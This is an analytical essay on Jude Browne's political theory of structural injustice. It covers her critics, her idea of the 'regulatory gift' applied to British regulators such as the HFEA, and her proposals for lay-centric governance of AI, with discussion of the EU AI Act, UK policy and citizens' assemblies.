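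Young contradicted herself about duty, and Browne avoids the word. Avoiding it does not settle the matter with Nussbaum. Philosophers usually hold that a person who never helps anyone has failed in an imperfect duty, even if no single refusal was wrong. If the same is true of imperfect responsibility, Rosa can be at fault for a lifetime of doing nothing. Otherwise, it is hard to see what makes imperfect responsibility a responsibility.

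Young's own book offers a solution. As Jugov notes, Catherine Lu's chapter in the volume draws attention to Young's view that people "can and should be criticized" when they do not act on their responsibilities. Browne could likewise say that Rosa may deserve criticism for never doing anything to help, but that this does not make her guilty of London's homelessness.

### From untraceable to traceable, and back

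Young separated political responsibility, which was for structural injustice, from legal and moral responsibility, which were for wrongs that someone had committed. Browne thinks political responsibility comes before the other two. Her example is the speech that the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg gave at a United Nations climate conference in 2018. Thunberg asked ordinary people to help change how whole societies live. She also told companies and states to stop doing things that everyone already knew were wrong, and called for new rules. Browne's view seems right. Laws against sex discrimination exist because people campaigned for them when employers could still discriminate legally.

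Browne also argues that an injustice can pass from one kind to the other. Her main example is again climate change. She quotes the broadcaster David Attenborough, who told the British Parliament in 2019 that fifty years earlier people had not known they were changing the climate. After scientists found the connection, people came to see some everyday acts as moral matters and began, for instance, to recycle plastic. With enough campaigning, a moral expectation can become law, as when a government bans some uses of plastic. The change can also go the other way, for example when people hand decisions to neural networks whose workings nobody can follow.

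Some injustices may never become traceable. Browne wants governments to address these anyway, through rules that people and institutions must obey even though no one has shown them to be at fault. Her earlier quota proposal, the critical mass marker, worked the same way.

Browne is less clear about what she means by tracing. No one can trace a particular flood to a particular driver, but scientists know that emissions as a whole warm the planet and that each driver adds a little. If that counts as tracing, Rosa's contribution is traceable too, since we know that more people looking for homes in London will push up rents. If it doesn't, climate change is still structural. Browne seems to use the looser standard for the climate and the stricter one for housing. A driver who knows about emissions is also in much the same position as someone with one of Sangiovanni's switches.

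### Does she win by definition?

Browne gives the same reply to the examples of trafficking, the rock and the torture machine. She finds that someone could trace the harm in each, so none was ever structural injustice in her sense. No counterexample of this sort could succeed, because a critic who traces the harm removes it from the category. To that extent she wins by definition, and she is open about this, since she set out to follow one strand of Young's thinking and see where it led. But her replies mostly show how she would classify the cases, and the critics may still prefer to classify them differently.

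Browne's way of sorting injustices is better judged by its usefulness. It helps in arguments where one side says that nobody did anything wrong and the other feels obliged to find someone to blame. Her reader can accept that nobody did wrong and still ask what should change. The sorting is less useful if almost every real injustice involves some traceable fault.

Untraceability also cannot explain why something is unjust. In *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory*, Gentile (2024) describes how the philosopher David Estlund compares structural harms to natural disasters and asks whether anyone can have a grievance when no one did wrong. Browne's answer to Reiman was that people contribute to structural injustice, often in predictable ways, but the same is true of traffic jams. Sandy's case is different because of how much she stands to lose. Young's definition covers this by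 requiring that social processes threaten large groups of people with domination or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities. Browne's account needs this requirement too.

### Powerful agents

McKeown's chapter is the main challenge to Browne within Browne and McKeown. She divides structural injustice into three types. It is pure when no one intended it, could have foreseen it or has the power to put it right. It is avoidable when powerful agents could foresee and remedy it but fail to. It is deliberate when powerful agents keep it going because they benefit, as she thinks multinational clothing companies do with sweatshops. She doubts that any cases are pure, though climate change might be one.

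Young invented Sandy to show an injustice without a culprit, but McKeown thinks Sandy's case is avoidable. In American housing courts, lawyers represent 90% of landlords but only 10% of tenants. A South Bronx programme that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. She thinks a government that knows this and does nothing is morally responsible, as are landlords who could charge less.

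Browne does not excuse such a government outright, since she accepts that bad housing policy may have contributed to Sandy's situation, in which case it falls under liability. But she asks who caused an injustice, while McKeown asks who could end it. A newly elected government may have done nothing to cause a housing shortage and still be the only body able to end it. On Browne's account, its responsibility for the structural part would be imperfect, which leaves it free to choose where to act. That freedom is much more appropriate for Rosa than for a housing ministry. Browne says that responsibility grows with resources, so the ministry would have much more of it than Rosa, but she does not say at what point failing to act becomes a fault.

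Jugov praises Browne's chapter as excellent and accepts her defence of individuals. When discussing other chapters in the volume, Jugov worries that giving states and elites a "free pass" for past neglect will leave them with less reason to act in future. One solution is to treat them differently from everyone else. According to Marin's *Structural Responsibility* (2024), Alasia Nuti holds states morally responsible because they can influence social structures, but not ordinary individuals, whose contributions are tiny. Browne could accept most of this without changing her view of Rosa. Some recent work on AI has followed McKeown. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper about the tests researchers use to compare AI systems, describes the injustices in that practice as avoidable.

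Marin also criticises Young for expecting people to act as citizens in general, by persuading others and joining campaigns, and overlooking the power their particular positions give them. The students who campaigned against sweatshops around 2000 were persuasive partly because the public saw university students as respectable and well informed. The same criticism applies to Browne, who imagines Rosa campaigning, persuading and voting, which any Londoner could do. But Rosa is also a tenant, and tenants can refuse as a group to pay a rent increase, although they could not build the homes that London lacks. Young put her hopes in civil society because she thought states were too close to private interests, while Browne believes that only the state can coordinate change on this scale.

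## Regulators, reproductive technology and AI

Browne wants to use Britain's public bodies against structural injustice. These bodies employ some 300,000 people and have budgets of more than £220 billion. She shares Young's worry that industry often wins the state over, but her research on British regulators led her to think that governments can do much of the damage themselves.

### The regulatory gift

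The usual explanation for a regulator that serves industry is regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who study it, define capture as what happens when an industry deliberately turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This need not involve bribes. Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England during the 2008 crisis, described how banks put so much money, time and legal effort into arguing that they were within the rules that regulators found it very hard to resist them. Regulators may also depend on an industry for technical knowledge, or come to think like the people they meet at work.

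In *The Regulatory Gift*, Browne (2020) describes a government that openly weakens its own regulators and tells voters that this is good for them. She takes the word "gift" from anthropologists, who have found that gifts are rarely neutral, because the giver wants an alliance and the receiver confirms that the giver chose well. When the British government proposed a bill in 2016 to cut regulation, the Confederation of British Industry, the country's largest business organisation, praised it for "pruning unnecessary red tape". Browne thinks such praise makes a government look good at managing the economy, which helps persuade the public that the reform benefits them.

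In her account, a regulatory gift has four features:

- a public narrative, in which the government announces that it is on the side of business and will restrain regulators;
- a reduction objective, since the main aim is to have less regulation, on the grounds that it holds back the economy;
- a corrective justification, which presents the cut as a cure for some fault in regulators, such as waste, secrecy or even capture;
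- a dynamic function, meaning that the reform goes on changing what regulators can do and what they think they are for.

The dynamic function does most to separate a gift from ordinary deregulation, because a government can repeal a rule and leave the regulator as it was. Browne also separates gifts from capture, in three ways:

| | Regulatory capture | Regulatory gift |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The industry, on its regulator | The government, for the industry's benefit |
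| How openly | Usually out of public view | In public, as a policy that voters should welcome |
| On what scale | One regulator or industry at a time | Potentially every regulator in the country |

Her main example began under the coalition government of 2010–15. Politicians of all parties had complained about "quangos", the unflattering British name for public bodies, and the Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude reviewed some 900 of them. A body could stay only if it performed a technical function, needed to be politically impartial, or needed independence to establish facts. The Public Bodies Act 2011 gave ministers the power to abolish, merge or alter the bodies. By 2015 the government had abolished 290, merged another 165 into fewer than 70, and moved the functions of more than 50 out of the public sector. It estimated the saving at £3 billion.

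These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Browne calls all 900 bodies "regulatory", but the review also covered museums and advisory committees, so many of the abolitions had little to do with deregulation. She also overstates the Act's effect when she writes that it let ministers bypass parliamentary debate. Both Houses still had to approve each order, although they could not amend it and spent far less time on it than on a bill.

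She has better evidence in what happened to the regulators that survived. Under a 2014 code, they were supposed to consider how they might support economic growth. The Deregulation Act 2015 made this a legal obligation, the Growth Duty, under which a regulator must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". Under the "one in, two out" rule, each £1 of new cost to business had to come with £2 of savings from existing regulation. By 2016 the government had raised this to £3 and set a new target of £10 billion in savings. A regulator that wanted a safety check costing clinics £1 million a year would then have had to cut £3 million a year of existing requirements, however much those helped patients. Regulators also faced a review every three years of whether they should exist.

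Browne intends the idea to apply to other democracies too. Her second example is Donald Trump's 2017 order that American agencies remove two regulations for every new one. Trump raised the number to ten in 2025.

It is hard to establish who initiated the reform. Browne describes the government as acting without any open or hidden demand from industry. Ministers' speeches cannot prove that, since business groups had campaigned against red tape for years, and she accepts that gifts and capture may be difficult to tell apart in practice. But a government is answerable for its policy whoever first asked for it, so the idea of a gift is useful even if lobbyists influenced the reform. Browne also accepts that some gifts serve the public by saving money or helping innovation. A gift can also lead to capture later, because a regulator that needs an industry's approval to survive has good reason to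 please it.

### The fertility regulator

Browne tested the idea on the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British fertility clinics and embryo research. A committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended creating the regulator in 1984, six years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. Warnock wanted its members to include scientists and doctors, but also wanted "substantial lay representation" and a lay chair, so that the public could trust it to be independent. Browne finds it difficult to imagine a better design.

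She gives two examples of what such a body can do. After long consultation with experts and the public, the HFEA recommended allowing clinics to replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, with mitochondria from a donor's egg. Parliament made this legal in 2015. The next year, the HFEA allowed the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of embryos for research. Browne concludes that good regulation can help innovation, because scientists were able to do controversial work with public consent.

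The government had planned to abolish the HFEA and give its work to the regulator of hospitals and care homes. It dropped the plan after fierce opposition, including from members of the House of Lords, one of whom pointed out that Parliament had spent more than 100 hours on the laws behind the HFEA. In 2015–16, the HFEA got 79% of its income from fees paid by the clinics and laboratories it regulated. It had 66 staff and a deficit of £885,483, and it could not recruit. It needed more money from clinics but also had to show that it was not a burden on them. Its board warned that the new measures would probably make it harder to enforce the rules, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics called a growth duty for such a regulator either unnecessary or "pernicious".

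These are mostly predictions, and several come from the regulator itself. Browne does not identify a clinic that the HFEA treated leniently because of the reforms. Both of her examples of good regulation date from years when the reforms were already under way, though the strictest measures were then very new. The case supports her conclusion that the gift has the "potential" to undermine the public interest, but not much more.

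In her 2025 book, *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, Browne adds that even a well-functioning HFEA has limits. It can punish a clinic that breaks its licence, but some effects of reproductive technology arise even when no one breaks a rule. Clinics already test embryos for conditions such as Huntington's disease. If they could also sell parents a choice of personality traits, in what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "genetic supermarket", only richer parents could afford it. Society might then divide into the genetically enhanced and everyone else, even though each couple only wanted the best for their child.

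### Where fault-finding stops working for AI

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. The liability model can be used to determine whether Vasquez was negligent and whether Uber had supervised the test properly. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

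Browne wants courts to keep asking such questions, but no court can deal with the gradual loss of human work and decision-making. If thousands of companies each hand some tasks to software because it is faster and cheaper, each acts reasonably, but together they may leave far fewer jobs for people. Browne was already working on this problem in September 2018, when she gave a talk called "100 Years to Bliss?" at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The title recalls John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that technology would cut the working week to fifteen hours within a century. She also asks which decisions people will still make for themselves, drawing on Hannah Arendt's idea of thoughtlessness, the habit of going along with a practice without considering what one is doing.

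The "ground truth" in the chapter's title, *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth*, is the set of answers that a machine-learning system learns from and that its makers check it against. In an example Browne takes from Cassie Kozyrkov, Google's former chief decision scientist, people building a program that recognises cats first label thousands of pictures as "cat" or "not cat". The designer has to decide whether a tiger counts as a cat, which depends on what the program is for.

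The choice matters much more in hiring. Designers have no picture of a good employee to label, so they use a substitute, such as the company's past hiring decisions. Amazon trained a recruitment tool on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and the tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". If the BBC had built such a tool in 1998 with past promotions as its ground truth, the tool would have learned to prefer men for senior posts, and this preference would have appeared to be a finding about merit.

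Browne argues that injustice, which already has convoluted social causes, becomes even harder to trace when opaque models are involved. A large neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and even its makers often cannot explain a particular result.

Some AI systems are unavoidably opaque, but opacity is sometimes a choice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case Browne discusses, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score although the company behind it kept its method secret. A law could require the company to disclose it. Auditors can also test a model without knowing how it works, for example by submitting the same CV thousands of times under men's and women's names. Nobody could have tested the BBC's managers this way, so AI may make some discrimination easier to trace, though auditing one model would not help with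 job losses across an economy.

A further difficulty is that untraceability alone does not make a loss of jobs unjust. Keynes thought that less work would be a blessing. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim also want regulators to take a structural approach to AI, but they pair structural explanations with a theory of justice. Such a theory could distinguish a society in which everyone works less from one in which half the population has no income. Browne had published an earlier version of her argument as a chapter in *Feminist AI*, "AI & structural injustice: A feminist perspective".

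### The rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring software. Browne calls it by far the most comprehensive political attempt to find or deter those directly responsible for harm from AI. She considers such laws vital, but thinks they neglect AI's structural effects.

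The Act requires a company that sells hiring software to check its data and keep records even if the company has never harmed anyone, so "fault-based" is an odd description of it. These duties are quite like the rules Browne wants for untraceable injustices. Her criticism is fairer if it is about scope, because the Act mostly deals with one system at a time. A hundred employers could each install a lawful system that does the work of their trainees, leaving school-leavers without entry-level jobs. The Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks to society as a whole, but it leaves much of that assessment to the developers.

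Britain has no equivalent law. In 2023 the government set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked regulators to apply them using their existing powers, an approach it called "pro-innovation". Browne argues that this approach fails to address structural injustice. For example, the data protection regulator oversees data and the medicines regulator oversees medical devices, but no regulator is responsible for AI's effects on work.

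The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025, and a bill introduced since then would have had little time to pass, so Britain very probably still has no general AI law in December 2026. In January 2025 the government instead accepted a plan for regulators to report each year on how they have helped AI-driven growth. This is very close to what Browne means by a regulatory gift. The same is true of the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, presented as simplification, to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software by up to sixteen months.

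### Lay governance

Browne begins her book with an interview in which the futurist Amy Webb says that people can improve technology through a thousand small changes, and that anyone who sees a problem should speak up. The interviewer replies that he is exhausted and that nobody would care what he said. Browne agrees with Webb about the small changes but thinks someone has to choose and coordinate them, so she relies on the state. Social movements can demand that employers keep training young people but cannot make every employer do so at once.

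The state can do this well only if industry does not run it. In *Putting the Public into the Public Body*, Browne (2025) therefore proposes "lay-centric" public bodies that would give more weight to public interests and less to private ones. She also wrote about structural injustice and regulators in a chapter of a 2024 UCL Press collection on law.

Browne takes from Warnock the principle that experts should not have the final say over technology that affects everyone. But "lay" at the HFEA means only from outside medicine and embryo research. Ministers appoint the members, and the chairs have included the lawyer Ruth Deech and the historian Lisa Jardine, who were hardly typical members of the public.

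To involve ordinary citizens, Browne turns to mini-publics. One kind is the citizens' assembly, which the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* describes as a group of about 50 to 150 people, chosen by lot, who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016–18 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It heard evidence on abortion over five weekends, in livestreamed sessions, and recommended a far more liberal law. In the referendum that followed, 66% voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

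The assembly was powerful partly because of events outside it. An earlier Irish convention had included both politicians and citizens. According to *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, the change to citizens alone came when abortion was added to the agenda, as an independent member of parliament had demanded in return for supporting a minority government. So politicians decided that the assembly would exist and what it would discuss, and voters made the final decision. A mini-public usually advises on a single question and then disbands. It cannot inspect a company or return to the subject when the technology changes.

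Browne proposes building features of the mini-public into permanent public bodies with regulatory powers. These bodies would also make policy recommendations and practise what she calls "structural speculation", thinking ahead about how a technology might change society even if nobody misuses it. In her summary of the proposal, she does not specify important details such as how many members would be ordinary citizens, how long they would serve, and whether they could overrule the experts.

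### Experts, lobbyists and ministers

Ordinary people regulating AI would have to follow a technology that changes from month to month, whereas the Irish assembly decided a moral question on which the medical facts were fairly stable. The HFEA offers a partial solution, since its scientists can explain whether a treatment is safe while its lay members help decide whether society should allow it. An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way, but it would need its own technical staff so that its members did not have to learn about the models from the companies that sell them.

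Choosing members by lot for short terms would protect them from one kind of capture, because they would have little time to make friends in the industry, but it would make them more dependent on whoever prepares their briefings. Longer terms would let members learn more but would also give lobbyists time to get to know them. A sensible compromise might be terms of two or three years, with a public record of every witness and a right for members to call their own. It also matters who sets the agenda. AI companies have run public consultations, and demnext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports the criticism that the companies keep control of the questions and need not act on the answers.

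Another problem is that structural injustice, in Browne's theory, comes from behaviour that most people accept, and a random sample of citizens will mostly accept it too. Many will like cheap AI services and have no plans to give them up. The Irish case suggests that people can move a long way from established rules once they have heard the evidence and each other, but Irish opinion on abortion had been changing for years. Citizens may not side with those who lose from a technology that suits everyone else.

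The most serious threat to a lay regulator, as Browne herself described, is abolition by a government that wants to please the technology industry. In 2023 ministers closed the AI Council, an expert advisory group, without needing a vote in Parliament. The HFEA was safer because it had a statute and defenders in the Lords. A lay body would need at least the same, as well as funding that neither ministers nor companies could easily cut. Carnegie UK suggests attaching mini-publics to parliaments instead, which would give them more stability and protection. But a parliamentary panel would not license or inspect anyone, so it would lack the powers that led Browne to favour the state.

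### Reception and the next book

The publisher's page for Browne (2025) includes praise from the public administration scholar Anthony Bertelli, who calls the book "required reading", and from the Cambridge political theorist John Dunn. Neither is an independent reviewer, since Bertelli was the discussant when Browne presented her ideas on public bodies at Penn State in 2021, and Dunn read and discussed her drafts. In an outside review of *Feminist AI*, Ericka Johnson (2025) welcomed its attention to the history of feminist work on technology, but her praise is for the collection as a whole.

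Browne has also presented the argument to general audiences. She discussed her work with the broadcaster Amol Rajan at the Hay Festival in 2021 and appeared with Alice Hutchings, who studies cybercrime, on the podcast *Tech Beyond Bros*. In her 2024 Alan Turing Lecture at King's College, Cambridge, she drew on the forthcoming book and again asked who has political responsibility for AI's structural effects. The American programme *AI's Promise & Peril*, from Alternative Radio, was recorded at the college on the same day and is probably the same lecture.

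Little is public about *Lay Governance*, the book Browne is writing with Phil Parvin, beyond its title and subject. They both took part in an April 2021 workshop on the subject, along with Bertelli and the democratic theorist Jane Mansbridge. Parvin has argued elsewhere that democracies should rely less on mass participation, because poorer citizens have largely stopped taking part. Choosing members by lot would bring some of these citizens back, if the state paid them for their time.
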